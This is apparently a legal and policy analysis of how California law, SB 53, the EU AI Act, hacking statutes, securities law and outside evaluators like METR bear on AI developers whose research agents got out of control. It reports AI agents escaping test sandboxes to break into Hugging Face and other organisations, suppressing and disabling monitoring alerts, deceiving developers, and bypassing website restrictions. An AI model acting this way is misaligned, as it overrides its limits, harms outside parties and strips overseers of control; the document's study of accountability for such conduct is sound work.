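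The deception claim is easier in one respect, because when the state sues under the Unfair Competition Law, it has to show only that a statement was likely to mislead the public, not that anyone relied on it or lost money. Bonta says OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. He also alleges that it never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI could answer that it was describing its products, or its aims, so the exact wording of its promises will matter.

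This claim could cover more of a developer's research than the nuisance claim, because it does not require an agent to escape. A developer that tells the public it monitors its research agents, but doesn't, may be breaking the law even if the agents never access anyone else's computer. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit cited by KQED that grades AI companies on safety.

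### Penalties and court orders

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. What this adds up to depends on what the court counts:

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action the agents took against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88m |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading promise (invented number) | 10 million | $50bn |

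Judges can set a lower amount per violation, and no court is likely to impose $50bn. But in 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 200,000 communications.

The demand for profits is harder to assess, because OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the attack. The state might instead claim part of what OpenAI earned from products it marketed with misleading safety promises.

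A court order could matter more than either. OpenAI can relax the rules it adopted in August on when staff should pause an activity. But if a judge imposed similar rules, OpenAI would risk contempt of court by breaking them, and the state could ask the judge to enforce them.

### What SB 53 makes a developer report

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, the most advanced models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it doesn't cover a model that reaches the same abilities with less computing.

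Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute lists four kinds of incident, and the July break-in fits at most one of them.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the July break-in qualify? |
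|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, resulting in death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

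SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The break-in came nowhere near that. The requirement of injury came partly from late amendments, which narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Without that limit, OpenAI's loss of control might have counted as an incident.

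KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second point is less clear, because the exclusion applies only to the fourth kind of incident and covers evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, while OpenAI designed its evaluation to bring out hacking. If the agents also deceived OpenAI's monitors, the state could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but it would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

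A later case may fit the law better. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were apparently doing ordinary work, so the exclusion for evaluations would not help OpenAI. The public can't check whether the company filed a report, because SB 53 keeps these reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

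California requires more disclosure from the victims of hacking. A company that loses people's personal data to a hacker generally has to tell them. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had taken such data, Hugging Face could have had to notify the public, but OpenAI probably had no duty to tell anyone.

### The duty to assess internal use

SB 53 covers research that never leaves the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500m must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and from models that get around human oversight. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

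The situation has changed since Stix and colleagues described it, because a state office now has a legal right to know how the largest developers assess the dangers of their internal models. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the law also protects employees who report AI safety violations. Staff may be the only people who know that a developer's summary leaves something out.

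But the law does not set a maximum level of risk or require an approval step for any kind of research. A developer writes its own framework and carries out its own assessments, so it could conclude that its agents need very little supervision. If it breaks its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1m per violation. In the invented example from the first section, a developer gained $20m a year by letting research agents work without approval. Even if it were certain to be caught, a single $1m penalty would leave it $19m better off.

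Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished. Newsom vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which was tougher. SB 53 became law only after its supporters softened it to overcome industry opposition.

### The AI Act's research exemption

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act otherwise requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attack.

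OpenAI has a good argument that the exemption covers the July evaluation. The company was testing its models, and most of the agents ran on a research model it never planned to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers take this view, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The exemption has a sensible purpose, since most experiments never affect the public and researchers would otherwise spend a lot of time on paperwork.

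The best counterargument is that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The July evaluation tested that model after its release, so the exemption arguably no longer applied to it. This would bring that part of the evaluation under the Act, but not the agents that used the research model.

Another counterargument is that Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to models it eventually releases, and that it then has to deal with risks left over from their development.

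The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents attacked live servers, though the company had planned to keep them in a sandbox. The wording may therefore give a company fewer duties when its containment fails by accident than when it plans a real-world trial, which would be odd.

If the Commission accepts the research exemption for a model that stays inside the company, a developer could keep its strongest research agents outside the Act indefinitely by never selling them. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, says the duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research agent that builds a developer's next commercial model might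 not meet those conditions, which would make it harder to keep outside the Act. No court has decided the question.

### Brussels asks questions

By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also got out of test environments, how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

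The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50bn would face a maximum fine of €1.5bn. If it saw a 5% chance of the full fine each year, its expected cost would be €75m a year, several times the $20m it gained in the invented research example. Unlike SB 53's penalties, a fine this large could change a decision about research agents, unless the research was worth far more than $20m, as it may well be for a leading developer.

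OpenAI might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for the July break-in, because the Commission's powers to enforce these rules only began on 2 August 2026. The duties themselves had already applied for a year by then. That argument would not cover the agent that got out of a training run on 20 September.

The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. It could threaten to restrict sales unless a developer changes its research, but a sales ban would not by itself stop an experiment in an American data centre. The power to demand documents may therefore be more useful at first, because regulators know little about what happens inside these companies.

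### Subpoenas and a letter from 15 states

American states have had trouble getting such information. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued less than seven weeks later, complaining that OpenAI had sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and published detailed technical and independent reports. The lawsuit strengthens the state's position because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over evidence.

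Fifteen other states sent OpenAI a joint letter. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they want the company to keep all relevant records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the break-in until it can show that the testing is safe. Alabama, which separately sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, also signed the letter.

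The demand to stop testing would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but a letter can't compel the company to do anything. The states say OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Pennsylvania's announcement wrongly describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released". The error matters legally because consumer protection law mainly concerns what companies sell and what they tell the public. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over a more familiar claim, that ChatGPT had harmed its users.

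### Why hacking laws fit poorly

Computer-crime laws generally require a person to have accessed a system knowingly or intentionally. Someone who broke into Hugging Face on purpose could go to prison, but OpenAI told its agents to hack targets inside a test, and there is no evidence that any employee wanted them to attack another company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, people would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

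A private lawsuit is testing how far this requirement protects a developer. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-crime statute, which also allows civil claims. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of accessing Hugging Face's systems "knowingly and without permission", and that the group relies on AB 316 to stop the company from blaming its agents' autonomy. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

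AB 316 removes a defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. The warnings in May and June partly support this claim, but knowing that agents have reached the internet is different from knowing that they will break into a particular company.

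Hugging Face would be the most natural claimant, since it owned the systems and had to deal with the intrusion, but it appears not to have sued. It worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly called the agents' autonomy "mind-blowing." A company whose business depends on AI developers may prefer to settle disputes with them privately. Without a claim from the victim, OpenAI may never have to pay for much of the harm to Hugging Face, which lowers s in the rule for dropping an approval step.

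### Research that harms nobody outside

The legal position is very different if the agents affect no one outside the company. Suppose a developer's agents design its next model, run the experiments and disable a monitor that slows them down. They do not access another company's computers, and the developer discovers the disabled monitor a week later.

| Legal rule | Agents harm an outsider | Agents stay inside the company |
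|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | Applies if the danger reaches enough people | Very hard to prove |
| Ban on deceptive practices | Applies if the developer misled the public | Applies if the developer misled the public |
| SB 53 incident report | Usually requires death, injury or catastrophe | Possible if a model deceived the developer |
| SB 53 framework and summaries | Apply to large developers | Apply to large developers |
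| AI Act | Disputed for unreleased models | Probably exempt, unless the work is essential to a product |
| Computer-crime law | Requires knowledge or intent | Unlikely to apply to the developer's own systems |

The rules that still apply in the last column mostly require a developer to be honest about its precautions, and none of them limits how much autonomy its agents may have. A developer could meet all of them by publishing a framework that gives its agents wide research autonomy, following it, and sending the state its summaries on time.

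Even the summaries may come too late if research moves very quickly. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of progress each week. At that pace, a developer reporting every three months would make about 13 years' worth of progress between summaries. The scenario may never happen, but outsiders would most need to know what the agents were doing in a case like this.

Four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November, asking the court to restrict such research before it causes harm. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the groups want to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. That would be close to a ban on research autonomy. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations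 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and lists other incidents, including an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico.

The groups face serious obstacles. Private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes count staff time spent responding to a practice as such a loss, which may help the groups. They also call recursive self-improvement an unlawful practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), but no statute specifically forbids it. They may do better by arguing that it is unfair, which leaves more to the judge's discretion. A judge might still decide that a question this large belongs to lawmakers.

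If the groups won, the court would have to define "autonomously". A narrow order might allow OpenAI's existing practice, in which people chose the priorities and agents did much of the rest, while a broad one could stop much of the industry's research. No court had ruled on the claim when the groups filed it, and Congress had not passed the federal AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported.

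## Anthropic: agents in research and the people who check them

Anthropic is one of the companies the four groups sued. Its agents do a growing part of its research, though not all of it, and its staff often use them through Claude Code.

### What staff hand to agents

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and analysed their use of Claude Code. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They would otherwise have skipped 27% of the work they did with Claude. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the interviews, staff gave Claude tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes or boring.

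These are people's own rough estimates. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered staff bands of 20 percentage points for the share of their work they could fully delegate. More than half chose the lowest band, which includes both 1% and 19%.

Usage records are better evidence of what staff actually allowed. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's February study, reports that people intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months. An intervention may be a correction rather than an approval step, so the fall could reflect better work by Claude as well as more trust from staff.

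The February study also covered customers. The median stretch of work without human input lasted about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of stretches rose from about 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, gave agents much more to decide. People picked ten ways in which models misbehave, such as deception and sycophancy, and the benchmarks that measured them. The agents proposed the training methods and data. Their best methods reduced the failures, including on a benchmark withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced weaker methods.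 The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers had only one attempt. But starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not improve the results, which suggests that people added little at that stage.

| Evidence | Who chose the question | Who directed the steps | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, August 2025 | Staff | Staff and Claude | Staff |
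| Claude Code sessions, December 2025 | Staff | Claude, with 3.3 interventions per session | Staff |
| Automated alignment researchers, August 2026 | People | Agents | Benchmarks and audits that people had chosen |

People chose the question in every case, but Anthropic has partly automated the approval of steps. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's most autonomous internal agents work in a sandbox or under a classifier, a program that screens their actions. Software also reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Some of Anthropic's agents therefore need only another program's approval, whereas at the online shop in the first section an engineer had to click "publish".

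### What the agents are worth to the company

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. These estimates give a rough idea of V, the gain from letting agents work. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without AI, so taking AI out of its research would slow the company by about 40%. An approval step that made the agents half as useful would slow it by about 20%.

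The estimate behind this is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

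The next models may be more useful for research. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. The unreleased model was only slightly ahead on the general index, so outsiders judging by public benchmarks could easily underestimate what such a model adds to research.

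### Three outside organisations

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The earliest cases dated from April. As in OpenAI's case, the models ran without the safeguards that customers get.

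Six runs is about one in 23,500, a rate that would produce about 43 intrusions in a million tests. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Its decision to publish suggests that it did not simply weigh the bad publicity against the chance of being found out, although OpenAI's disclosure had made silence riskier.

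Anthropic's explanation changed over the following month. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but another recognised this and carried on. By 31 August, after Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that a Claude model also took unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests, Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models. They had reasoned their way back to believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

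### What stopped and what continued

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and had restarted them under new rules by the end of August. It also paused some reinforcement learning. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models, but Anthropic says the pause applied only to higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks).

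In October, the same review found more problems. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, in tests and in internal use. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, the ban will last until the company is confident it can control its agents. The ban covers evaluations, though some of the unwanted actions happened in ordinary internal use.

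| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How it found the problem | Traced the break-in to its agents after weeks of warnings | Searched old test records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Training | Paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks and its largest run for longer | Paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, some of them still paused on 31 August |
| When an alarm goes off | Staff should pause the activity unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes | Software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
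| Internet access, from October | Barred when training its most advanced models | Barred in internal evaluations |
| Researchers' own agents | Kept working | No announced halt, but wider monitoring |

Anthropic's automatic block is the stronger safeguard against a fast accident like the one at PocketOS, provided the classifier recognises the action. Neither company took agents away from its researchers, but OpenAI gave up more in one respect by holding back a specific large run. Anthropic has not published figures for the computing power or time it lost, so outsiders can't tell which company slowed down more.

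Anthropic's best claim to caution rests on steps it took before these incidents. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and in some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about people who approve things without proper checks evidently applies inside a leading developer too. In April, Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those it was using, and withdrew the faulty ones until it had fixed them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

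Anthropic says it did this because its internal agents had outgrown its access controls and its new model had become a target for well-resourced attackers. No public failure forced it to act. A later experiment suggests the freeze was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly.

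### The pause promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under earlier versions, the company promised to pause work on a model it considered too dangerous for its existing safeguards. In February 2026, it weakened that promise so that it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*.

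Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" caused by competition and the US government's dislike of regulation. A developer that stops while others continue loses its lead and may leave the least careful company in front. Anthropic replaced its fixed tripwires with regular risk reports and published safety plans.

The argument is reasonable, but the exception removes the promise to pause when it would matter most. Like the promises in OpenAI's framework, this promise adds to R, the loss from a damaged reputation. Under the new policy, that addition disappears when a strong competitor is close behind, which is also when V is highest. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, considers the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor with weaker safeguards,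 and presumes that Anthropic would not pause. The old promise was also less binding than it sounded, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise it.

Anthropic still paused some training that summer. By then, more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

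The policy also has an early-warning threshold for research, based on whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the report, where it put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

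In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' later assessment. She wrote in a post, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. The main public measurement has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't settle whether progress has doubled. The answer therefore depends on who makes the judgement, which under the policy is Anthropic.

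### Inspectors who cannot give orders

METR was questioning those judgements before it had an office at the company. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that the conclusion relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

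In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did this because it wants the public to be able to hold it accountable, but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors.

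Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into each category.

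METR's study of the research speed-up had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair safety reason as well as a commercial one, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR on the question that matters most for research autonomy.

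OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four assessors would make it harder for OpenAI to silence criticism by ending one agreement. But an agreed scope can leave out the worst events, as happened when the outside study of the Hugging Face break-in covered only one week in July. METR's broader access at Anthropic should make it easier to trace the full extent of a problem.

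Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR is small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. METR took no payment for its study of the speed-up, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, and it has twice publicly disagreed with Anthropic about automated research. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners can demand changes, while METR can only publish its findings. No published account reports that METR has gotten Anthropic to withdraw a permission from a research agent.

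### What shareholders could sue over

An inspector's report could have more effect once investors can use it in court. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It warned in the filing that insurance might not cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies use such warnings, called risk factors, to tell investors what could go wrong.

Under section 11 of the US Securities Act, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the filing contained a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a developer sells $50bn of shares with a filing that says it monitors its research agents closely. If the price falls 20% when it emerges that the agents had been switching off their monitors for months, the buyers could claim up to $10bn. The company could reduce that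 amount by showing that something else, such as an EU investigation, caused part of the fall.

Unlike most of the laws in the previous section, this one can apply when agents have harmed nobody outside the company. Google's parent, Alphabet, faced a similar case under a related rule against securities fraud. In 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network, and kept it quiet. In its reports to investors, Alphabet still described such problems as something that might happen. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350m.

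A developer's lawyers could respond to this risk by checking that the monitoring works as the filing describes, which would make the company more careful. They could also advise it to disclose less. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the main anti-fraud rule unless it makes another statement misleading. Anthropic admitted in its August account that flawed training environments still get past its checks. A listed company's lawyers might prefer to cut such a sentence or replace it with a general warning that research agents may act unpredictably. That warning protects the company in court without changing what the agents are allowed to do.

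### Who could order a limit

Public shareholders will be able to sue Anthropic but will have almost no say in how it is run. According to Fortune's October article on the share structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. The seven co-founders own a holding company whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders keep that vote even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do. They lose it once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

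This protects the founders equally from investors who want faster research and those who want more caution. Amodei and two other co-founders signed the open letter on pacing, so they may well choose caution, but outsiders can't make them. Management can restrict research agents at any time, with or without a written policy, and can lift the restriction just as quickly. METR can reveal how much freedom the agents have, and shareholders can seek damages if the company misled them about it, but neither can revoke the agents' permissions.

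The trustees have more power than either, because they can replace most of the directors, who can overrule management. They also own no shares that would gain value from faster research. Their power has no end date, though the company's rules allow it to be amended. To use it in decisions about research autonomy, the trustees would need to know what the agents were doing, and METR's staff are among the few people outside Anthropic who could tell them.
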